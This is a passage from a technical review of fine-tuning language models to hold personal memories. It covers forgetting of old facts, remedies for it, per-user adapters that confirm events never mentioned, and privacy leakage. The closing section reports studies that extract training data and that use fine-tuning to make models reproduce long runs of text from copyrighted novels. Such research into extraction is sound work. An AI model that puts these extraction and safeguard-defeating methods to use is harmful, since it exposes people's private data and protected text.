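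In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions that included people not covered in that training. When every fact of one type was new, such as every person's university, accuracy on previously learned facts of that type fell by more than half. The model's attention to the person's name in the question also fell. A penalty that held the attention outputs steady reduced the damage, so the change in attention was probably a cause.

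The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things in different models. One study checked whether the overall pattern of attention stayed intact in small models trained only on biographies, while the other measured attention to a name in a model trained on general text. Memories in the feed-forward layers may have been damaged in both cases, with the second model also losing some attention to the name.

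The studies are harder to reconcile on when the damage occurs. In the biography study, old facts collapsed before the model had learned many new ones. Dang and colleagues usually trained for three passes, and they say the model needed 20 to learn most of the unknown facts. Yet in the experiments on real-world facts by Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams, new facts did little harm until the model had learned them. One possible reason is that a model that starts out confidently wrong about new people must first unlearn those guesses, which disturbs the old facts too. PaLM 2 may also have favored the correct answers by a wider margin for facts that appeared many times in its pre-training data, so those facts would have taken longer to lose.

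Dang and colleagues also varied the wording and meaning of the test questions separately. Accuracy on the reasoning task used for training was 25.6 per cent lower after training on unknown facts than after training on known ones. It was 16.6 per cent lower on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 per cent lower on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Damage therefore also spreads through similar wording. A developer who turns a diary into questions of the form "Where was Ana on …?" may do the most harm to the model's answers to other questions that start with "Where was".

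Some of the old facts are probably still in the weights. When Dang and colleagues finished the training with a small batch of known facts, the model also regained accuracy on known facts outside the batch, including types of fact the batch didn't cover. It couldn't have relearned those from the batch, so the earlier training must have made them harder to recall without erasing them.

### Protecting old facts while learning new ones

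The crudest remedy is to freeze part of the network. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, the model kept 93.1 per cent of the known facts in the test but learned only 1 per cent of the new ones. When they trained only the feed-forward blocks, it kept 78.2 per cent and learned 94.1 per cent, almost the same as when they trained everything. Freezing the feed-forward blocks therefore suits a developer who wants to change a model's manner without changing what it knows, but not one who wants to add memories.

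**Replay** mixes old material into the new training data, which protects the material it repeats. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training set consisted of known facts. The model still got 99 per cent of these right at the end, but its accuracy on known facts left out of the set fell by 15 points. In *How do language models learn facts?*, replay reduced the final loss of old facts and helped to restore damaged ones, but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The old data may also be unavailable, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, because few developers have the text that a model was pre-trained on.

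In a method they call **KnownPatch**, Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts alone, then on known facts making up 5 to 20 per cent of the total. With 20 per cent, the model came close to one trained on known facts throughout. A model trained on the same mixture in random order did worse. If the method is used to store a diary, the last stage could damage the model's memory of the diary in turn, so it is worth checking for this.

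**Self-distillation** supplies the term that was missing from the loss in the Bergadena example. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. Then they trained on all the facts with

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the usual loss, and KL is the measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities that context distillation also uses. The student has to learn the new answers while otherwise predicting much as the teacher does. These are the results beside four methods that restrain the weights directly, each at its best setting:

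| Method | Known facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights that seem important) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A limit on the size of an update applies equally to changes that affect Milan and changes that don't. The teacher's probabilities carry some information about which changes do, because they show which rival answers were plausible. Matching only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position protected old facts as well as matching the full vocabulary, while matching 76 random tokens gave no protection.

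The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After training on 15,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where facts appear only in passing, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 1.7 points below the best reached in any run. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was 7.4 points below. The test had only 229 questions, so each one was worth about 0.4 points.

With the LoRA adapters described earlier, a low rank only slightly limits the damage to old facts while the adapter is attached. Detaching the adapter restores every old fact.

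Other self-distillation methods use a teacher that changes during training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, apply context distillation to the student's own answers, with a worked example in the teacher's prompt. They report more learning and much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning across three skills learned in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method, SDPO, balanced learning a new task and keeping old abilities better than GRPO did. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO in continual training and sometimes collapsed, partly because the teacher and student reinforced each other's quirks. Kaplan and colleagues' method avoids this feedback because its teacher is frozen.

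### Giving new facts their own place

The remaining remedies avoid the conflict by storing new facts in weights that the old ones use little or not at all. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, worked with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one feed-forward block. The layer has a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. For each batch of new text, the training program scores every slot i:

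score(i) = (share of the batch's lookups that use i) × log[(B + 1)/(b_i + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and b_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. If all 1,000 batches use a slot, its score is zero, because log(1,001/1,001) is zero. If nine use it, the program multiplies its share by 4.6. The program then trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

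The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured its score on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse training. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse training as with the other two methods. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, but the model also forgot less with sparse training when all three methods used the same optimiser. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were pre-trained without them, and also reports little forgetting.

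Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, move the new material out of the main model altogether. They train a second language model, the memory, to imitate a search engine that looks up similar passages in the new data and reports which token came next. A small network called the router then mixes the two models' predictions at every token:

p = (1 − λ)p_main + λp_memory

The router sets λ separately each time. In one answer about earthquake waves, λ averaged 0.20 on words such as "the" and 0.99 on the digits of the result.

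Full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on a set of biology tasks from 6.6 to 41.2, but lowered its average on five general tests from 83.2 to 51.8. LoRA reached 32.1 on biology and 73.6 on the general tests, while MemSFT reached 42.9 and 83.6. Mixing an equal amount of general data into the LoRA training helped, but LoRA still scored below MemSFT on both biology and the general tests. The biology data consists largely of DNA and protein sequences, which look nothing like ordinary text, so full fine-tuning probably did more harm here than it usually does. When the models were trained on legal tasks instead, full fine-tuning lowered general test scores by about 10 points, and MemSFT again did not lower them.

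None of these tests used a personal history, and the methods had different models and tasks, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another. Their costs are easier to compare:

| Remedy | What it needs during training | What it adds when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data, and more training steps | Nothing |
| KnownPatch | A set of facts the model is known to have | Nothing |
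| Self-distillation with a frozen teacher | A second copy of the model, run on every batch | Nothing |
| Sparse memory | A memory layer, and a record of which slots general text uses | The memory lookup, in place of a feed-forward block |
| MemSFT | A memory model, a search index and a router | A second model, of 8 billion parameters in the main tests |

For a single diary, a frozen teacher looks like the best option because it adds computation only during training. MemSFT becomes more attractive when many models need the same material. One memory served four Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters, and preparing all four took 22 per cent of the computation that the researchers estimated for full fine-tuning. However, the memory and the main model must share a token vocabulary, and both must run for every answer.

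## Adapters trained on one person's history, and the answers they invent

If a company stores every customer's history in one shared set of weights, each new customer's facts could disturb what the model has learned about the others, just as Bergadena disturbed Milan. Giving each customer a separate adapter prevents this. The server attaches Ana's adapter when Ana writes and a different one when her sister does.

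The design has other advantages. An assistant with Ana's history in its weights doesn't have to search her diary or reread it with every message, so a long history takes no more computation per answer than a short one. It may also pick up how she writes, which a few retrieved passages convey poorly. The company can replace or discard one person's adapter without touching anyone else's. Ana could also train it on her own computer and keep the diary there, although an adapter can itself leak what it has learned.

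Training time and storage depend on the size of the adapter. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained a rank-128 adapter for each of 50 invented people to store a backstory of about 3,000 characters. Each adapter took up to ten minutes to train on a single graphics processor and filled about 361 megabytes. At that rate, a million users would require up to 19 years of processor time and about 361 terabytes of storage.

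### Fifty invented people and 600 questions

Claude wrote the 50 backstories and 12 questions about each. Six were about something in the backstory, such as the city where the person lives. The other six were about plausible things that the backstory never mentions, such as a peanut allergy, and the right answer was that the subject had never come up. This gave 300 questions of each kind.

Deng trained the adapters for Qwen3-4B on about 12 question-and-answer pairs per person, with 20 passes over the data. For comparison, a search program copied the five best-matching passages of the backstory into the prompt of the model without an adapter. Deng instructed this model to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the passages weren't relevant. In a further test, Deng instructed the model with the adapter to give the same answer if it wasn't sure.

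| System | Absent facts recognised, out of 300 | Present facts recalled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no history | 29 (9.7%) | 10 (3.3%) |
| Retrieval with the instruction | 297 (99.0%) | 106 (35.3%) |
| Adapter | 26 (8.7%) | 169 (56.3%) |
| Adapter with the instruction | 160 (53.3%) | 126 (42.0%) |

Without the instruction, the adapter failed on 274 of the 300 questions about absent facts, typically by confirming something the backstory never mentioned. Deng had predicted the opposite, that the adapter would correctly abstain and retrieval would not.

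The figures for present facts come from the paper's appendix. The main results table instead gives 73.7 per cent for the adapter and 70.7 per cent for the adapter with the instruction, which would be 221 and 212 questions. The two tables give the same figures for absent facts. The appendix is probably right, because the introduction also gives 56.3 per cent and a later experiment starts from 42.0 per cent. Each table also combines the two scores into one. The appendix's combined scores follow from its percentages, but the main table gives 0.611 where its percentages work out to 0.608.

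Retrieval's 99 per cent on absent facts is less impressive given that it scored only 35 per cent on present ones. A program that answered "no, we have not discussed that" to every question would recognise all 300 absent facts and recall none of the present ones. Its 300 correct answers would beat the adapter with the instruction (286) and without it (195), though not retrieval (403). The search program probably supplied the facts that the model failed to recall. A backstory of 3,000 characters has perhaps 750 tokens, and the program cut it into passages of 256 tokens, so five passages would have covered all of it. In most of those cases the model must have had the fact in its prompt and either abstained anyway or worded its answer in a way that the marking rejected.

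### Why the weights never come back empty

When a search finds nothing useful, the model can detect this by comparing the question with the passages in its prompt, none of which mentions a peanut allergy. A developer can also have the search program score how closely the best passage matches the question and block the answer if the score is too low. A failed search is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that Ana never mentioned the subject, since the program may have missed the record.

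An adapter has no such records, and it always produces an output. The simplified memory that Kaplan and colleagues used to explain forgetting also shows why the strength of that output is a poor guide to whether an event happened. Suppose an adapter has stored one event, Ana's missed ferry, under a key of length 1. A vague question about the ferry might overlap with that key by 0.8. A clear question about a train Ana never missed might also overlap by 0.8, because it involves the same person and a similar mishap. Both questions retrieve 80 per cent of the stored answer, and nothing in the result shows which question is about a real event.

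Deng's training data made the problem worse, because every question in it had an answer. The loss fell almost to zero on those pairs, and no example rewarded the model for saying that a subject had not come up. Huet and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which also saw only questions with an answer, never reported a missing event. The 8.7 per cent therefore doesn't show how well an adapter could do with abstention training. Protective scenes were an attempt at such training for fictional characters, and a developer could similarly add questions about things that Ana's diary never mentions.

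According to Deng, a purely parametric system cannot tell whether it has seen something before. The results don't fully support this. With the instruction to abstain, the adapter gave 134 more correct answers on absent facts and 43 fewer on present ones. If the model had no information about which facts were present, the instruction should have affected both kinds of question about equally, so something in the model or in the questions distinguished the two kinds.

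### Clues in the wording

The wording of the questions may explain this result. Deng trained small text classifiers on the questions about 30 of the people and tested them on the questions about the other 20. Given only the question, without the backstory or answer, DistilBERT was right 89 per cent of the time about whether the fact was present or absent. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 85 per cent of the time.

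Deng sees this as useful for systems that combine the two kinds of memory, because a classifier that needs little compute can send each question to the adapter or to retrieval. But it makes the test less reliable. If the wording reveals most of the answers, a system can score well on absent facts by learning that the answer to "Has this person ever mentioned…?" is usually no. Ana's real questions wouldn't have this pattern, because she would word "Which ferry did I miss?" the same way whether or not she had missed one. A fairer test would ask the same question about two people, one whose backstory contains the fact and one whose backstory doesn't.

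The model's judgments of its own answers were unreliable. For each question, Deng had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether the adapter's answer and the retrieval answer were correct, then used the one the model was more confident in. The model preferred the adapter's answer on 238 of 240 questions, half of which were about absent facts.

### Switching off part of the adapter

To find out which weights were responsible, Deng measured how much each part of the 50 adapters had changed the model. The largest changes were in the query weights of the last 15 of the model's 36 layers. Query weights help determine which earlier tokens a position draws on. Across the adapters, larger changes to these weights were associated with better recall of present facts (a correlation of 0.41) and worse recognition of absent ones (−0.49).

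Deng then set this part of each adapter to zero and repeated the questions:

| Part set to zero | Change on absent facts | Change on present facts |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights, layers 21–35 | +33.0 points | −19.7 points |
| Query weights, layers 5–19 | −3.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Value weights, layers 21–35 | +18.7 points | −12.0 points |

Zeroing the late query weights raised the number of correct answers about absent facts from 121 to 220 and lowered the number about present facts from 126 to 67. The same change in earlier layers did almost nothing, so the location matters. But zeroing the late value weights, which supply the content that attention passes on, had more than half as large an effect as zeroing the query weights, so the query weights are not solely responsible.

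Deng concludes that the same weights produce both recalled and invented facts, and argues that mere damage to the adapter would have lowered both scores. But zeroing a large part of the adapter weakens it, and a model with a weakened adapter and an instruction to abstain may output "we have not discussed that" more often, whatever the question. This would raise one score and lower the other without any special mechanism for inventing answers.

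The experiment also suggests how unstable the figures are. Deng had not saved most of the original adapters, so had to train new ones with the same recipe. Before any zeroing, the new ones recognised 121 absent facts, compared with 160 in the main test, which apparently used the same instruction.

### Style, a second model and real reviews

The study's evidence is stronger for style, at least for one model. Deng took 50 real authors who had each posted at least 50 short stories online and trained a rank-64 adapter on each author's stories. Deng then tested how well the model predicted the last 100 characters of stories it hadn't seen. The adapter improved the log-probability by 0.473 per token over the plain model, which makes each actual token about 60 per cent more probable on average. Retrieving the author's other stories improved it by only 0.060, and putting the whole history in the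 prompt improved it by 0.076. The adapter did better than retrieval for all 50 authors.

Judgments of the generated text were more mixed. Asked which of two continuations sounded more like the author, two Anthropic models chose the adapter's in 60 and 68 per cent of the comparisons they could decide. Amazon's Nova Premier chose it in only 46 per cent. The one human judge preferred the adapter's 23 times out of 29, but that judge was Deng, the study's only author.

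When Deng repeated the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage in style disappeared. The adapter beat retrieval by 0.003 per token, well within the margin of error. The weakness on absent facts remained:

| Absent facts recognised, out of 300 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with the instruction | 297 | 290 |
| Adapter with the instruction | 160 | 53 |
| Adapter | 26 | 9 |

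The Llama adapter recalled more of the present facts, 207 compared with 169. Deng suspects that Llama's heavier training to follow instructions makes it more confident and leaves less room for a personal style. The two models also differ in size, vocabulary and pre-training data, and the training recipe was designed for Qwen. Llama also predicted the stories better before the adapter was trained, so an adapter had less room to improve its predictions.

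In a test on real product reviews, the adapter trained on a few of a person's reviews and ratings, then predicted that person's other ratings correctly in 63 of 200 cases. Answering "5" every time would have been right in 119. Some of the failures were format errors, since 41 answers were something like "4/5" or a piece of a review instead of a single digit.

Deng reports that restricting the same adapters to the digits 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100 per cent, and concludes that they had only stopped following instructions. But of the 200 original answers, 159 were already single digits, and 96 of those were wrong. If the model always picks the most likely token, the restriction leaves those 159 answers unchanged and can correct at most the other 41, for a maximum of 104 correct answers. The perfect score must have some other cause, so it is not good evidence that the adapters had learned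 people's tastes.

### Was this fact in the training data?

A developer who trains an adapter knows exactly what data went into it, and could use that knowledge to train a second network to flag questions the data doesn't cover. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) tried this in November 2026 with Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model.

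The study's script generated 2,000 fictional people by combining 40 first names with 50 surnames. Each had a birth year, a city, a street address, a housemate and the year they moved in. Suslov fine-tuned all the model's weights on 155,844 questions and answers about half of these people, for five passes. The model then correctly answered every question in a sample of 384 from the training data. Because every first name and surname appears in the training data, the model can't identify someone outside it by an unfamiliar name and has to recognise which first names and surnames go together.

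Two small networks, which Suslov calls experts, then monitored the model's internal states. The Knowledge Expert takes the state at the last token of the question, condenses it into 128 numbers, and predicts whether the question concerns people in the training data, people left out of it, or one of each. The Decision Expert takes these 128 numbers and the model's internal states after the question and after the answer, and labels the answer as reliable, questionable or without evidence in training.

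The Knowledge Expert was right 68 per cent of the time on 2,000 test questions. Always choosing the same category would give at most 40 per cent. The result depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | People in training | People left out | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as "Was Ada Dalewood born in 1961?" | 83.5% | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Open, such as "In what year was Ada Dalewood born?" | 50.9% | 52.8% | 28.7% |

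A yes-or-no question contains the claimed fact, which may make it easier for the model to match it to something it has learned. An open question gives only the name, which leaves the model more room to invent an answer. On open questions, the Knowledge Expert was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for giving the same answer every time.

The Decision Expert did better, at 74 per cent, because it could also use the model's state after answering. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer reached 55 per cent. Suslov points out that this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the 128 numbers, since the text classifier had no internal states. In another version, the Knowledge Expert could also search all of the language model's weights, split into 291,121 pieces, but its accuracy barely changed, from 68.35 to 68.55 per cent.

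A developer can make the warning system stricter by increasing the penalty for wrongly accepting an answer as reliable. When Suslov did this, the Decision Expert's accuracy rose from 65 to 73 per cent on people left out of training, but fell from 87 to 73 per cent on people in the training data.

So the internal states carry some information about what a model has learned, contrary to Deng's broader claim, but not enough to rely on. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Suslov picked the best of several runs by their test results, and each used the same random seed. A personal assistant would face a harder problem. The model had learned nothing about the people left out of training, whereas Ana's adapter has learned a lot about Ana and has to detect that one evening is missing.

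### Facts in separate table rows

Another approach is to change where the facts are stored. Li (2026) argues in *User as Engram* that a personal memory has two parts, the facts about one user and the skill of reasoning with facts, and that an ordinary adapter mixes them. In Li's example, Maya has told her assistant that her cardiologist is Dr Vasquez. The assistant should be able to name the doctor when asked, and also to use what it knows when Maya says she is visiting her daughter in California and asks where to go for a heart check-up.

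Li reports that adapters are good at the first kind of question and poor at the second, because training on a handful of examples ties an answer to a particular cue. The effect depends on the model. With a small model without instruction tuning, personal adapters lowered the score on indirect questions by 0.133 on average and gave 85 per cent of users worse results. With four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they raised the score by 0.088 to 0.217 and gave at most 20 per cent of users worse results. Li attributes this difference to a strong model supplying the reasoning that the adapter lacks.

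The second complaint is that an adapter affects text that has nothing to do with the user. Li trained adapters for 20 invented users on a model with 1.22 billion parameters, then measured how well the model predicted general web text. Its loss more than tripled, rising by an average of 1.784 bits per byte. Each fact had a single-token answer and got 1,500 training steps, so these adapters probably did far more damage than lighter training would.

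Li's alternative uses Engram, a network design that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 and that shares its name with a company launched in June of that year. An Engram model is an ordinary language model with a large lookup table attached to a few of its layers. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers in the table. The network fetches those rows and adds the result to its internal state:

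h' = h + αWe

Here h is the state before the lookup, e is the content of the rows, W is a matrix learned in pre-training, and α is a gate between 0 (ignore the rows) and 1 (use them fully).

Storing a fact about Maya takes three steps:

1. The program takes the words that should trigger the fact, such as "My cardiologist is", and calculates which rows they lead to. There are about 16.
2. It adjusts the numbers in those rows until the model continues with the right answer. All the other weights stay frozen.
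3. It saves the changed rows as Maya's personal table. The server puts them in place when she sends a message and restores the originals afterwards.

In a test with 16 facts, writing a fact raised the gate at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99. The internal state stayed exactly the same at every other position in the sentence, because those positions read rows that the program had not changed. Loss on general text rose by 0.00005, about 34,000 times less than with the adapters. Storing 100 facts for a user took 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for an adapter.

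The rows can't combine facts, so Li adds one shared adapter, trained on other users, to supply the reasoning. On indirect questions, this combination was on average 5.6 times as accurate as personal adapters. Facts also interfere with one another when one user has many of them. With 1,000 facts, the model's first choice was right only about a third of the time.

The most serious limit is that the table responds to exact words. When a question repeated the stored wording, Engram's first choice was right for 68 of 100 facts, while retrieval was nearly perfect. With reworded questions, Engram reached 96.9 per cent and retrieval at most 75 per cent. Engram did better only because the program had stored each fact under every wording that Li anticipated, and users will think of others.

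This design could in principle return something like an empty result. The server has a record of which rows belong to Maya, so it could check whether her question leads to any of them and make the model abstain if it doesn't. However, a question about a stored fact in unexpected words would also lead to none of her rows, and the model would then wrongly abstain.

The opposite error is also possible. "My favourite spice is" and "My sister's favourite spice is" end in the same three words. If the lookup uses only those words, it retrieves the same rows for both sentences, and the model may give Maya's favourite spice as her sister's unless the gate stays closed. Li's recall tests don't cover this case.

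### Keeping track of what changed and whose it is

Systems that automatically generate adapters often confuse a user with someone else. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which extends RPMem's approach.

Each time RPMem merges a new session into its memory, it can dilute what was there before. If each merge keeps 90 per cent of the old content, only about 3 per cent of the first session is left after 32 more. DPPM therefore processes the history in two ways. Its evidence path takes a weighted average of all the sessions at once, so an early session counts as directly as a late one. But an average is the same in any order, so it can't tell whether Ana became a vegetarian or stopped being one. The delta path goes through the sessions in order and corrects its memory S at each step:

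S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t(β_t ⊙ (q_t − S_(t−1)ᵀk_t))ᵀ

Here q_t represents the new session and k_t is its key. The product S_(t−1)ᵀk_t is what the memory currently holds under that key, so the program writes only the difference between the new content and the old. The gate β_t controls how much of the difference it writes for each number (⊙ means multiplying number by number). The system then blends the results of both paths and turns them into one adapter.

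Chen and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks of how well a model takes a user's preferences into account. These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-4B:

| Method | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.5 | 37.7 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 33.0 | 45.3 |
| Retrieval | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| Mem0, a text memory | 30.5 | 75.5 |
| RPMem | 45.7 | 82.5 |
| DPPM | 54.2 | 86.8 |
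| The user's true preferences in the prompt | 61.1 | 93.5 |

The two adapter systems had an advantage over the text methods because their memory networks trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmarks, though about other users or topics. The comparison between DPPM and RPMem is fairer because both used the same frozen encoder, and RPMem did no better when given as many trainable parameters as DPPM.

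Much of the gain came on questions where the model should not use a memory. Some questions in PersonaMem-v2 test whether the model wrongly attributes another person's information to the user. RPMem got 13.7 per cent of these right and DPPM 50.2 per cent. DPPM also gained 21.7 points on questions that test whether the model follows a request to stop using something it was told. Those questions measure only the model's behaviour, and the information may still be in the adapter.

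Both categories differ from Deng's absent facts, where nobody had told the model anything. When the model makes an error about another person, it takes a fact from the history and attaches it to the wrong name. DPPM still answered half of those questions wrong, so an assistant built this way might tell Ana that she is allergic to penicillin because her sister once mentioned having that allergy.

### What people read and what they know

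Most of the histories in these experiments were invented, but Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *From Retrieval to Weights*. They collected the Google search histories of 515 people, with their consent, and downloaded the pages each person had visited. For 150 of these people, they trained a personal adapter each for Qwen3-0.6B on the text of those pages, which was mostly German. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight into a magnitude and a direction.

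The adapters did learn something personal. On unseen pages from the same person's history, an adapter lowered the loss by 0.380 per token compared with the plain model. The reduction was 0.107 smaller on other people's pages, so a bit more than a quarter of the improvement was specific to the person. The rest was a general gain from training on text of this kind, and it helped the model predict strangers' pages too, so the spill-over that Li measured on unrelated text isn't always harmful.

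Each participant had also answered 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. If an adapter captured what its owner knows, the model should give the same answers as that person, including the wrong ones. Wigbels and colleagues tested this with 138 participants, after correcting for the model's preference for certain phrases. Guessing would match a participant's answer 25 per cent of the time. The plain model matched it 33.7 per cent of the time and the adapted model 32.9 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

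The adapters mostly added knowledge. They made the right option more probable on questions that the participant had answered correctly, but when the participant had chosen a wrong answer, they made that answer less probable, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Adding passages from the participant's pages to the prompt didn't bring the model any closer to the participant's answers.

The model's small size may be part of the reason. With or without an adapter, it answered fewer questions correctly than three quarters of the participants, so it had little chance of imitating them. The questions also covered general knowledge and were not specifically related to the pages each person had read.

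Wigbels and colleagues suggest another reason, which would apply to larger models too. People often look things up because they don't know them and then forget the answer, so a search history contains much that its owner never learned. An adapter trained on Ana's searches might therefore answer as if she knew the whole timetable for Split, even though she looked at it once and still missed the ferry. To test this, the researchers propose writing new questions from each participant's pages and checking how many that person can answer.

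## Private data in trained weights: leakage and law

A stranger who gets hold of Ana's adapter can ask it the same questions that she does. If it correctly answers that she missed the ferry to Split on 3 March, it has worked as a memory but also leaked a diary entry. Xu and colleagues' best adapter recalled some 8,000 phone numbers without an error, so it would also leak all of them to anyone who could query it in the same way.

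Any language model memorises some of its training data, but fine-tuning on one person's history makes this much more likely. Most sentences in pre-training appear only a few times among trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning may go through a diary twenty times, and a developer who wants good recall will also rewrite each entry many times. Personal details such as phone numbers are also hard to guess, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them, whereas it can lower its loss on a sentence about ferries by learning how people usually write about ferries. An adapter often has enough spare capacity to store such details, and anyone who obtains Ana's adapter already knows they are about her.

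### Measuring a leak

Extraction tests check whether a model will output its training text. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, count a passage as memorised if it appears in the fine-tuning data and some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. Verbatim extraction requires an exact match, usually of a minimum length to exclude chance matches. A high extraction rate proves that the text is in the weights, but a low rate doesn't prove that it is absent, because a different prompt might have worked.

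Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful by itself, for example if the data came from a clinic's patients. The usual clue is that the model predicts a text unusually well compared with how it predicts similar texts, or with how it predicted the same text before fine-tuning. Suppose a test flags 30 per cent of the texts that were in the training data and 1 per cent of those that weren't. If half of the candidates were in the data, 97 per cent of the flagged texts are correctly flagged, but if only one candidate in 1,000 was, 97 per cent are false alarms. Researchers therefore report what share of the training texts a test finds when it is set to flag only a small, fixed share of other texts.

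It might also be possible to tell whose data an adapter learned. On average across many people, Wigbels and colleagues' adapters predicted unseen pages from their owner's browsing history better than pages from other people's. The researchers did not test whether this difference could identify an individual.

The third method uses planted strings, often called canaries. Before training, the developer inserts an invented secret, such as "Ana's locker code is 4071", and afterwards ranks all possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2019, called exposure:

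exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

If the planted code ranks first among the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, its exposure is 13.3 bits. At rank 100 it is 6.6 bits, and at rank 5,000, about where an unlearned code would fall on average, it is 1 bit. Exposure can reveal partial learning before the model outputs the code. But it measures learning of the planted code only, and a real diary entry may be repeated more or less often and be easier or harder to guess.

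The choice of measure can reverse a result. Wang and Li describe a 2022 experiment that used membership inference and exposure, and found that training only a model's last layer caused more memorisation than full fine-tuning or small adapters. Wang and Li used a plagiarism detector and found that full fine-tuning caused by far the most memorisation. However, they also trained two more layers along with the last one, so the experiments differ in more than the measure.

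### Results for full fine-tuning and adapters

Wang and Li fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 for ten passes on scientific papers published after GPT-2's training. They then had each model generate 1,000 samples from only a start-of-text token, and used the plagiarism detector to look for exact copies, paraphrases and condensed ideas.

With full fine-tuning, copying and paraphrasing increased with model size, and repetition mattered too. In the repetition test, the dataset stayed the same size but was filled with copies of fewer papers. When each text appeared 20 times, or 200 times over ten passes, more than half of GPT-2 Small's samples contained paraphrased training text. With a rank-16 adapter, the rate stayed near zero regardless of model size or number of copies.

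The adapters also did well on a looser test, which compared embeddings of the samples and the training texts. After full fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations between patients and doctors, the median sample had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with its closest training text. Wang and Li treat 0.8 as the threshold for a close match. No sample from the corresponding adapter reached that threshold, and fewer than five samples from adapted versions of Llama 3.1 8B did.

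Their conclusion that LoRA could help protect privacy is too optimistic for personal memory. Their prompts contained no information about the training data, whereas someone who wants to know about Ana will mention her. They acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more. The adapters may also have learned less of the text, because they put them only on attention, where Back and colleagues found weaker memory than in the feed-forward blocks, and apparently used the same learning rate for every method, although adapters usually need a higher one.

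Two later experiments found more leakage. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation in adapters after 20 passes over the training data. Joining several training examples into one long sequence reduced memorisation so much that the researchers had nothing left to protect, so they trained on the examples separately. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, on emails from the energy company Enron. Precision, normally the share of extracted strings that are genuine, was near zero before fine-tuning. After five passes it was between 18 and 35 per cent, depending on how the researchers queried the model.

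| Work | Data | Training | Passes | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Scientific papers, each repeated 20 times | Full, GPT-2 Small | 10 | Paraphrased text in over 50% of samples |
| Wang and Li | The same | Rank-16 adapter, GPT-2 Small | 10 | Near zero |
| *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* | Enron emails | Full, LLaDA-8B | 5 | Precision of 18–35% |
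| *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* | 3,000 examples per model | Adapter | 20 | "Substantial memorization" |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Together with Xu and colleagues' results on phone numbers, they show that an adapter can leak a great deal if it is trained thoroughly enough, as a personal memory needs to be.

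### Old memories that fine-tuning revives

Fine-tuning can also expose text that isn't in the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages from novels. They then gave the models summaries of other books, with none of the books' text except phrases a summary happened to share.

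The researchers measured the share of a book's words that fall in matching runs of at least five words, combining 100 attempts per passage and excluding phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4 per cent of the average book and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After training only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models covered an average of 48.5 per cent of books by other authors. The longest runs exceeded 460 words.

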